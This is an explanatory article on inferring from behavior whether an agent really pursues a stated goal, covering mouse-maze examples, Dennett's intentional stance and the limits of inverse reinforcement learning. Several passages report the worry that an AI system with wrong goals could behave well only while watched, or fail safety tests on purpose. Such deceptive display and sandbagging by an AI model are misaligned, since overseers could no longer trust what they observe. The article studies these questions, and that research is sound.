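# Judging from behavior whether an agent is really pursuing a stated objective

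## What it means to pursue a goal, and what can look like it

An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a government, an animal or an AI system. Many agents have a stated objective, which is a goal they declare or are given. An observer who sees only what they do may want to know whether they are really pursuing it. The usual example is a mouse that repeatedly chooses between two arms of a maze, one of which holds cheese. If it mostly ends up at the cheese, people say that it wants the cheese.

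In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect what an animal does, and from habits, which may persist after they stop making sense. A goal steers behavior toward whatever would achieve it, and it combines with new knowledge about the world. Psychologists test for this by changing the payoff. For example, they move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat stops running to the old spot after very little retraining, they take this as evidence of a goal and not just a habit. If a rat runs to the same cheese in the same arm ten times, the payoff hasn't changed, so many explanations besides wanting the cheese fit its behavior.

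### Five rival explanations

The mouse may have another goal. If the cheese is always in the left arm, a mouse that likes the left arm (because it is dark, say) will collect as much cheese as a mouse that likes cheese, and the two will behave differently only when somebody moves the cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in simulated mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. But *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that the same agent heads for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others, so neither goal alone describes it.

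The runs may instead be a display, meaning that the agent chooses its actions for what they make an observer believe. A mouse putting on a display goes to the cheese while someone watches and does something else when alone. People and governments are much more likely to do this than mice are. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about AI systems, that one with the wrong goals could behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, whenever that served those goals.

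Exploration can also look like pursuing a goal. A mouse new to the maze may enter an arm just to find out what is in it. Such a mouse will try both arms early on, return to whichever it knows less about, and later settle into a steady choice. An early visit to the cheese may therefore be curiosity, and an early miss may come from a mouse that likes cheese very much but has not yet found it.

No single stable goal explains an incoherent agent's choices. The mouse goes left on one run and right on the next though nothing has changed, and its past choices are a poor guide to its later ones. In the extreme case, it chooses as if by flipping a coin.

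Lack of ability mostly produces the opposite mistake, making an agent that is pursuing a goal look as if it isn't. A mouse with a blocked nose may want the cheese as much as any other mouse and still find it only half the time. If the blocked nose is the problem, the mouse's choices should improve when the task gets easier. Arghal and colleagues looked for this sort of pattern by having a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 up to 15 by 15. The model chose the best move less often as the grids grew and filled with walls, while rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. This suggests that the errors came from limited ability. But in a variant where the grid also held a key that opened nothing, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Those errors look more like the result of a second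 goal, or of a pattern learned from puzzles in which keys matter.

### Weighing the explanations

To compare explanations, an observer has to work out how probable the actions are under each one. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives an agent's action in each situation. For the mouse, it can be a single number, the probability of choosing the cheese arm. A reward function (or utility function) represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome, such as +1 for cheese and −1 for none. A planner is whatever turns the goal into the policy, including any biases and mistakes, so the mouse's nose, memory and attention are all part of its planner.

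Real planners make mistakes, and the standard way to model this is to treat the agent as noisily rational, so that it chooses better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 the mouse is equally likely to choose either arm, and as β grows, its probability of choosing the better arm approaches 1. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) work through the mouse example with the rewards just given and β equal to the natural logarithm of 2. The cheese arm then gets weight 2 and the empty arm weight ½, so the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 2 / 2.5, or 0.8.

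Suppose the observer watches ten runs and the mouse goes to the cheese in eight. A seeker who succeeds 80% of the time produces that particular sequence with probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 0.0067. A coin-flipper produces it with probability 0.5¹⁰, about 0.00098. The sequence is therefore about 6.9 times more likely to come from the seeker than from the coin-flipper. Each success multiplies the odds in favor of the seeker by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. (The natural logarithm of the ratio, averaged over the ten runs, is 0.19 per choice, which is also this mouse's score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness.) A seeker who never errs would produce this sequence with probability zero, so an observer who made no allowance for mistakes would have to reject the right explanation after a single miss.

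The probability that the mouse wants cheese depends on both the ratio of 6.9 and how likely that explanation seemed beforehand. An observer who at first thought the two explanations equally likely should now give cheese-seeking a probability of about 87%, and one who started at ten to one against it should give it about 41%. Further runs with the same success rate would soon bring their estimates together, since sixteen successes in twenty raise the ratio to about 47.

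More watched runs would not help against a display. A mouse that seeks cheese only while watched also goes to it with probability 0.8 in every watched run, so the observer learns nothing about whether it is the real seeker, even after ten thousand runs. Ten runs with a hidden camera would be more informative. If the performing mouse does not know about the camera and chooses an arm at random when it thinks it is alone, eight successes in those ten runs would favor the real seeker by 6.9 to 1. Moving the cheese gives even stronger evidence against the mouse that likes the left arm. If that mouse goes left 80% of the time and the cheese is on the right, eight visits to the cheese in ten runs are 4,096 times as probable from a cheese-seeker.

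So the choice of trials can matter far more than their number, and the trials that arise naturally or in training may be poor ones. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove that if mazes that distinguish going to the corner from going to the cheese are rare enough, an agent that always goes to the corner can score as nearly optimal under the usual training objective. Their remedy is an adversary that keeps picking the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. For an agent that ignores the cheese, these are mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

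Some trials cannot distinguish, even in principle, an agent that is pursuing a goal from one that isn't. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none. Every route is then equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one that is just wandering.

### The intentional stance

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say a mouse has goals. The most influential defense of doing so comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. One can assume that it will do what it was designed to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without caring what is inside. Or one can take the intentional stance and treat the thing as a rational agent.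 One works out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The mouse has smelled cheese on the left and mice want food, so one predicts that it will go left.

Dennett holds that any system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behavior. An obvious objection is that the strategy also works on a lectern, since we can predict that it will stay in the middle of the lecture room by supposing that it wants to. Dennett replies that the stance adds nothing here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move and chose the desire to fit. Comparing likelihoods leads to the same conclusion, because the hypotheses "it wants to stay" and "it is a lectern" make its staying put equally certain.

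Does whether something has goals depend on the observer? Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then predicts is a matter of fact. He imagines Martians so good at physics that they could predict Wall Street particle by particle, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. He argues that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors by countless different movements of finger and vocal cord, all with the same effect on the market, and what those movements have in common is visible only from the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary for AI researchers, gives the observer a slightly larger role. It says that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, though there is a fact about how well the stance models the system from a given observer's point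 of view.

Dennett's intentional stance has two weaknesses as a way to judge a stated objective. First, its rule for ascribing desires starts with those a creature ought to have, such as desires for food and comfort, and treats what a person freely says as the best evidence of anything more specific. These defaults are sensible in ordinary life, but they assume sincerity, which is what is in doubt when a politician or a company declares a goal. Second, two interpretations of a person may predict their behavior about equally well. Dennett accepts that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they want.

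In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) argues that saying an agent pursues a goal should let us predict what it will do in new circumstances. As in the test with the rat and the water, Shah's example changes the circumstances, this time for two programs that play tic-tac-toe identically. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a giant table of moves. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the table program keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone. Only the searching program seems to have been trying to win. Shah acknowledges that one could say the table program has the goal of following its table, and knows of no principled way to rule such goals out, though they plainly should not count.

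### Behavior or inner structure

In Shah's example, the two programs work differently inside, which leads them to behave differently once the rules change. Researchers disagree about whether a system is goal-directed because of its internal workings or because of how it behaves when conditions change.

Adam Shimi, who works on AI alignment, argued that goal-directedness should be defined by behavior. Shimi reasoned that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed to learn whether it will be safe and useful, and both depend only on what it does. Two systems that act alike in every possible situation should therefore count as equally goal-directed, even if one contains a huge lookup table and the other a little man. "Behavior" here means the complete behavior across all environments, which nobody ever observes. Shimi restated this view in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021),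 explaining that knowledge of a system's internals is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do, but does not define whether it is goal-directed.

Critics replied that some concepts, such as anger, describe an agent's internal workings. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether they will throw a punch, but people can be angry without punching and can pretend to be angry, so a definition in terms of punches would miss most of what anger is. The critics' main technical example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The full program searches through many possible continuations of the game and picks moves that do well in a lot of them. Its value network, which judges positions, still plays Go very well without any search. Someone watching the games would find it hard to tell that the two work differently, but knowing the difference is very useful for predicting their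 moves in positions that nobody has seen them play. Another critic thought that Shimi had the causal order backward, since having a goal produces the behavior.

Shimi agreed that equal safety probably does not imply equal goal-directedness, because other things affect safety too. But Shimi argued that if a truly angry person and someone pretending to be angry would act the same in every situation, the difference cannot matter to someone who only wants to know whether they will throw a punch. The critics doubted that any two real, finite systems with general intelligence could always act the same without thinking in much the same way.

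Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, use Bayes' rule to compare two descriptions of a system: as an agent optimizing something, or as a device that maps inputs to outputs. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, purely reacts to the board when it runs without search. Describing it as a device takes a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is far shorter, so Orseau and colleagues think it strongly invites the intentional stance. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* uses an example from computer science to show that a system's behavior and mechanism can differ in this kind of classification. A machine whose every step is fixed can emulate one whose steps are not, which makes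 it nondeterministic in its behavior but deterministic in its mechanism. The policy network might likewise count as goal-directed by its behavior but not by its mechanism, since it runs no search for winning moves.

The two camps are closer on practice than on definitions. For example, the mouse that performs only while watched is not a cheese-seeker by Shimi's standard, because its complete behavior includes what it does alone, but no record of watched runs will reveal this. A commenter asked Shimi about a system that behaves however it likes for a while in order to deceive. Shimi answered that the system must at some point act toward its goal to achieve it, but was not sure that anyone could detect the deception before then.

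Arghal and colleagues use both kinds of evidence. They scored their language model's moves and also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover where the model represented itself and the goal square. The recovered maps were coarse, but the moves were broadly consistent with them. This helps an observer distinguish lack of ability from indifference to the goal. A move that is wrong for the real maze but right for the maze as the model represents it is a sign of a poor map.

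Rajcic and Søgaard think that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not go for cheese it could only eat tomorrow. Someone has to choose a description of the goal before scoring the mouse's runs or training a probe on its brain, and the score then reflects how well that description fits. The objection is weaker when there is a stated objective, because the statement narrows the choice, though it doesn't settle it completely. A mouse whose stated objective is to get the cheese may carry it to the end of the maze and leave it uneaten, and whether that counts as success depends on what whoever set the objective meant by "get".

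## Inferring a goal from actions: inverse reinforcement learning and its limits

Comparing a cheese-seeking mouse with a coin-flipping one is easy because the observer starts with only two explanations. Often the observer has no such short list. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search many reward functions, sometimes infinitely many, for those that best explain what an agent did. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and computes a policy that earns a lot of reward. Economists make similar inferences from purchases, which they call revealed preference.

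### How the method works

The observer first describes the environment: the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The description includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much a reward's value shrinks with each step the agent has to wait for it. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is two steps away is worth 0.81 now. The usual methods assume that the agent also knows the environment, which is wrong if the agent is still learning about it.

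Next, the observer assumes a planner, such as a perfectly or noisily rational one. For each candidate reward function, they work out what policy the planner would produce and how probable the agent's moves are under that policy. They multiply this probability by how plausible the reward function seemed beforehand, then rescale the products to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of four cells. At every step it goes left or right, and if it walks into a wall it stays where it is. It goes right three times and reaches the last cell. If the agent is perfectly rational, these moves are consistent with a reward of 1 for every step that ends in the last cell, a reward of 1 for every move to the right (including moves into the far wall), or a reward of zero whatever it does. Either of the positive rewards makes going right the best action in every cell, and with zero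 reward both actions are equally good.

Modeling the agent as a noisily rational planner makes the reward functions slightly easier to tell apart. With γ = 0.9 and the reward at the end, the four cells have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, counting all the discounted reward the agent can collect there and afterwards. From cell 3, the agent can go right to a cell worth 10 or left to one worth 8.1, so with β = 1 it goes right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.9)), or 0.87. The table gives the same calculation for every cell and reward function.

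| Reward | Right from cell 1 | Right from cell 2 | Right from cell 3 | All three moves | Probability if all three started equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 50% |
| For moving right | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 38% |
| Zero everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 12% |

The reward at the end is the best explanation only if the observer assumes a small enough reward for moving right. If the observer had assumed a reward of 2 for each move to the right, an agent with that reward would make fewer mistakes, the three moves together would have probability 0.68, and the reward for moving right would become the best explanation. A perfectly rational agent would behave the same way with either amount.

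Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed a perfectly rational agent and worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Let R be the list of rewards for the states, P_π the table of probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, P_a the same table for an agent that always takes action a, and I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

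(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to an agent that keeps following the policy. For the reward at the end, these values are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The inequality holds when no other action would lead, on average, to a state with a higher value. Since R = 0 always satisfies it, Ng and Russell needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but nothing in the agent's behavior supports preferring that function to the other solutions.

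A later version, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), allows for mistakes by the agent. It makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(total reward along the path), so paths with equal reward are equally likely. This formula gives the most random, or maximum-entropy, distribution over paths that matches the observed averages, such as miles of highway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, with reward depending on 22 features of roads and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the driver's route, against 72% for a model in which drivers take the fastest route.

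These figures measure how well the model predicts routes, and a model can predict well with the wrong reward function. Ziebart and colleagues point out that once the averages match, the fitted policy does as well as the drivers' own, whatever the drivers' real weights were. This result is useful for imitating taxi drivers, but less helpful for learning whether they avoid left turns because the turns are slow or because they are dangerous.

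### Two kinds of ambiguity

A goal is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, given the assumptions made. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why a rational agent's reward function may not be identifiable, which they call representational and experimental.

Representational ambiguity comes mostly from the choice of units. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what a rational agent does in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the cells of the corridor create the same incentives as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. This kind of ambiguity also includes a constant reward function, which no experiment can exclude because it makes every policy optimal. Whether this is a serious problem for an observer depends on how an indifferent agent picks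 its actions. If it picks at random, thirty consecutive steps to the right would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. If it may do anything, including walk right forever, no record of its behavior is evidence against indifference. Amin and Singh therefore require a method to recover the reward function only when the agent isn't indifferent.

Experimental ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In the corridor, we can easily remove it by adding three cells on the right and starting the agent in the last one. An agent that wants to be in the old last cell will walk back to it, while one that likes moving right will stay against the new wall.

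Amin and Singh prove that this works in general for a rational agent if the experimenter can rearrange the environment at will. In their setup, each place has a reward. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of places, by staying in one or jumping to the other, then repeatedly compares the winners with each other to find the best place and the losers with each other to find the worst. For every other place, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best place or the worst. An agent with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1 would leave cell 3 for any chance of reaching cell 4. An agent with rewards 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1 would leave it only if that chance were above two thirds. The experimenter can find each reward to any precision by adjusting the odds, halving the range of possible values each time. Because the experimenter can test all the places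 at once, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of places.

Real experimenters can seldom make an agent jump between places, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls. The agent lived on a 10 by 10 grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. They did better by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. For example, an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square x may also like a square y that lies on the way. The experimenter can move the walls to find out whether it does, then move them again to find out how far away x has to be before the agent settles for y.

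Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove a related result for agents that mix some randomness into good choices. An observer who watches such an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine its reward function up to a constant. So an observer who knows how the agent turns goals into actions, and has enough freedom to experiment, can learn nearly everything about its goal from behavior.

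### When the planner is unknown

People forget things, plan badly and have systematic biases, and an observer may not know which of these flaws a person has. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows an agent's complete policy π but nothing about its planner, the function p that turns a reward function R into a policy. This observer can already predict every action, so watching the agent further would teach them nothing. A pair (p, R) fits the behavior if p(R) = π.

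Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial, but its conclusion is serious. An agent that walks to the end of a corridor might hate being there and have a planner that always goes right, whatever the reward. Extending the corridor would not help, because for any behavior and any reward function, some planner links the two. An assistant that doesn't know the agent's reward function cannot play it safe either. Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the assistant does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the largest possible.

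Many of the fitting pairs are strange, and three of them are also very simple:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. The agent wants nothing, and its planner returns π regardless.
- A greedy planner with a reward for doing whatever the agent does. The reward is 1 for the action that π takes in each state and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
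- An anti-greedy planner with the opposite reward. The agent loses 1 for the action that π takes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The anti-greedy pair is an example of a more general trick. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then applying −p to −R gives p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. If p is rational and R is a love of cheese, then −p is anti-rational and −R is a hatred of cheese. The rational cheese-lover and the anti-rational cheese-hater make the same choices in every maze. Moving the cheese or hiding the camera exposed the other impostors, but neither test can distinguish these two mice, because both run to the cheese wherever it is and whether or not they can see a camera.

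### Why simplicity does not help

An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when infinitely many theories fit their data. Nobody would seriously believe that the mouse is anti-rational, and we might hope this is because that explanation is needlessly complicated.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding an instruction to the program for the simplest pair that fits, so that it applies the planner to the reward function, turns it into a program for the policy π. A few more lines make it output any of the three strange pairs (for the indifferent planner, "ignore the reward and return π"), so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. The program for the cheese-hater is only two minus signs longer than the one for the cheese-lover.

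For human beings, they argue, the sensible pair of planner and reward takes longer to describe than the strange ones, because it would have to give the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, supported by examples like this one and by the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method for inferring what people want. Other versions of the simplicity rule do no better. Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't increase the penalty on the indifferent planner. Penalizing only complicated rewards favors the zero reward, and penalizing only complicated planners favors the greedy planner.

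The argument has a known gap because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the sensible pair and everything else takes thousands of lines. Translating programs from one language to another adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be arbitrarily large, depending on the two languages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like negating a reward function are short, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The gap doesn't help an observer much, because choosing a language that makes the sensible pair short requires first deciding which pair is sensible.

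An explanation that is "not much longer" can also be much less probable. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so 20 extra bits, or two or three characters of code, make it about a million times less likely. If an agent really consists of a search routine and a short statement of its goal, simplicity might favor the true pair by that much, but the theorem doesn't settle whether it does. For people, if the sensible pair is indeed the longer one, the same prior counts against it.

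### Shared assumptions and learned planners

People nevertheless work out each other's goals all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, and their theorem implies that nobody could learn them from behavior alone. An observer who adopts them can immediately rule out the anti-rational mouse.

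The agreement has limits, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. They also cite experiments by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing the opposing argument. Shared assumptions therefore rule out absurd explanations but may not decide between two ordinary ones, such as weakness and insincerity when a politician breaks a promise.

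Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the other two tens. The cards make that unlikely, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging by his confidence. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether it computes its chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior, provided the variables mean what their names suggest. With a human brain, someone would have to find the variables first. In practice, an observer would wait for a hand in which Alice knew what Bob held. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would help, but only because the observer already assumes a great deal about how people like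 Alice think.

Another proposal is to learn the planner from data. An observer might watch the agent in tasks where its goal is known, fit a planner to its behavior there, and use that planner where the goal is unknown. Or they might start from a noisily rational planner and adjust it until it fits the agent's behavior. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning planners with neural networks in 2019. Skalse and Abate (2024) report in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this work ran into significant practical difficulties. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) write in *Human irrationality* that it had very limited benefit over simply assuming noisy rationality, and that Shah and colleagues attributed this to the networks being less reliable than exact planning.

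Better networks might fix that, but the observer would still have to be right about the goal in the training tasks or right that the planner is nearly rational, depending on the approach, and behavior cannot establish either. Chan and colleagues used simulated people to test reward inference because of the same problem. With real people, an experimenter would need to know what the subjects really wanted in order to check the answers, and the subjects' own reports may contain the same biases as their behavior.

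### Planner models that are slightly wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines mathematically, for the standard planners, whether an observer who gets the planner roughly right will also get the goal roughly right. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way. Assuming noisy rationality is much safer, because it leads to a reward function with the right optimal policies whenever the real agent has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best ones, whatever the exact probabilities. A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the rewards. But a wrong discount factor, or a wrong description of what the actions do, removes the guarantee for every standard planner.

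That analysis counted any difference, however small, as a failure. Its sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that any error about the discount factor or about what the actions do, however tiny, can produce a distance of 0.5, at which the two reward functions are almost unrelated.

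A made-up example shows how a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can grow. Suppose that entering a certain cell of a corridor gives a reward of 900 and leaving it on the next step gives a penalty of 1,000. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the later penalty is worth exactly 900 now, so the two cancel and don't affect its behavior. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can therefore add both to the inferred reward function without making it fit the agent's behavior any worse. But if the agent's discount factor is really 0.91, the later penalty is worth 910. Under the inferred reward function, the agent would then lose 10 by entering the cell, which would easily outweigh a reward of 1 at the end of the corridor.

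Small errors in the observed policy can be as damaging. Skalse and Abate prove that for any planner whose policy changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisily rational one, nearly identical policies can come from reward functions almost as far apart as the scale allows. This can happen when a goal is weakly held. With a reward of 0.01 at the end of the four-cell corridor, a noisily rational agent goes right from cell 3 about 50.5% of the time, and with a reward of −0.01 about 49.8% of the time. An observer who misjudges the frequency by one percentage point may infer the opposite goal.

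These are worst cases, so they are weak evidence of how large the error usually is. The rewards of 900 and 1,000 look contrived, and an observer with a sensible prior would give such a reward function little weight. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the true one is still among them. In an extreme case from their first analysis, where only one transition carries any reward, a wrong discount factor doesn't matter because it does not affect which policies are best.

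### Preferences that shift with time

Even a correct planner model may not be enough to infer an agent's goal if the agent discounts the future the way people seem to. With a constant discount factor γ, each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt) for some constant k, better fits the behavior of people and other animals. Early steps of delay then reduce a reward's value by a larger proportion than later ones, so preferences can reverse as time passes.

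Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym. Joining gives a reward of −1, working out on the next step gives −16, and the benefits on the step after that give 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t. From outside the gym, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person should join. Once the person has joined, working out is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

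Such a person's behavior depends on how they handle the reversal. Someone who sticks to the original plan joins the gym and works out. Someone who does not foresee the reversal joins but then goes home, and someone who foresees it never joins. All three have the same reward function. An observer who sees a person pay for a gym and never use it might wrongly conclude that their stated objective of getting fit was insincere.

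Skalse and Abate then suppose that the observer knows which of these types the agent is and has unlimited data. They prove that in almost any environment, the agent's behavior still fits another reward function, under which a different policy would be best for an agent with a constant γ. The exception is when both ways of discounting treat the first step of delay alike. So an observer may predict exactly what the agent will do and still not know what it should do if its γ were constant.

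### When mistakes make a goal easier to infer

Chan and colleagues found that some irrationality often makes an agent's goal easier to infer. They simulated eight kinds, such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and noisy choice, in small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions, and told the observer exactly which kind the agent had and how strong it was. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality let the observer infer the reward function more accurately than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses.

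The reason is that a rational agent may act the same way under many different goals. In the corridor, a rational agent walks straight to the end whether the reward there is 1 or 5. A noisily rational agent with β = 1 turns back from cell 3 about 13% of the time when the reward is 1, but less than 0.01% of the time when it is 5. An observer who knows β can therefore use the agent's mistakes to infer how much it values the reward. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four reward functions, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if their reward function gave enough weight to speed, and the observer gained about half of the information needed to tell the four apart.

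All this requires a roughly correct model of the agent's mistakes. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated a systematically biased agent as if its errors were random, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. If a short-sighted agent took a small reward nearby, such an observer would conclude that it cared little about a larger one farther away. An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength often did much better than one that assumed random errors, as did an observer that mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

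This result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, which concern the worst case over all possible reward functions, including some very odd ones. Chan and colleagues averaged over a few dozen ordinary ones. An observer who can draw up a short list of plausible goals is closer to Chan and colleagues' situation, provided the list contains the true goal. But nobody has repeated these experiments on people whose goals are known independently.

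### Testing one stated objective

When an agent states its objective, the observer can check whether that reward function satisfies Ng and Russell's inequality instead of searching for every R that does. If an agent says that it wants to be in the last cell of the corridor but turns back at cell 2, the inequality fails, so the agent is not rationally pursuing that goal. If it walks to the end, the inequality holds, but this doesn't confirm the stated goal, because an agent that likes moving right would also pass, and so would an indifferent one that took the same path.

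Testing a stated objective also takes fewer experiments than Amin and Singh's procedure, which measures the reward of every place. The observer needs only an environment in which the stated objective and its rival would lead to different actions. Extending the corridor, for example, shows in one experiment whether the agent wants to reach the old last cell or just likes going right. But the observer has to think of the rival first. An agent that says it wants x and also secretly likes y will pass every test in which y lies on the way to x.

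The observer can choose tests where the discount factor γ doesn't matter. A rational agent with a reward at the end of the corridor walks right for any γ between 0 and 1. But γ does matter if a mouse says it wants as much cheese as possible and has to choose between one piece two steps away and two pieces five steps away. The nearer piece is better whenever γ² is greater than 2γ⁵, or γ is below about 0.79. Taking it counts against the mouse's statement only if the observer knows that the mouse's γ is above that threshold.

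The planner remains the hardest part. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers every reward function, including the stated one, so a defender of the agent can always say that it pursued the stated goal but planned badly. To prevent this, the observer has to establish what the planner can do before looking at the disputed behavior, for example from tasks in which the goal is not in doubt. If a mouse finds water without error in a difficult maze but keeps missing the cheese in an easy one, its defender must assume a planner that fails only when the goal is cheese. Such a planner is possible, but most people would find it more plausible that the mouse is indifferent to cheese.

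An agent with a stated objective also knows what the observer will check, which makes a display more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning can represent a display as a reward for being seen to do the right thing, but only if the description of the environment includes who is watching. If the corridor has four states, one per cell, a reward function cannot distinguish an agent that wants the last cell from one that wants observers to think it does. Giving each cell a watched and an unwatched state, for eight in all, makes it possible to express the difference. Amin and Singh's experiments could then in principle tell the two agents apart, as long as the observer can see what happens in the four states where the agent believes nobody is looking.

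## Formal measures of how goal-directed a behavior is

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function for any agent, even a mouse that chooses between the arms of a maze at random. It doesn't measure how much of the agent's behavior that function explains. Several researchers have proposed measures of this, which an observer can apply to a stated objective or to a whole class of possible goals.

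### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The mouse's score of 0.19 comes from a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues based it on Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing when it helps predict behavior.

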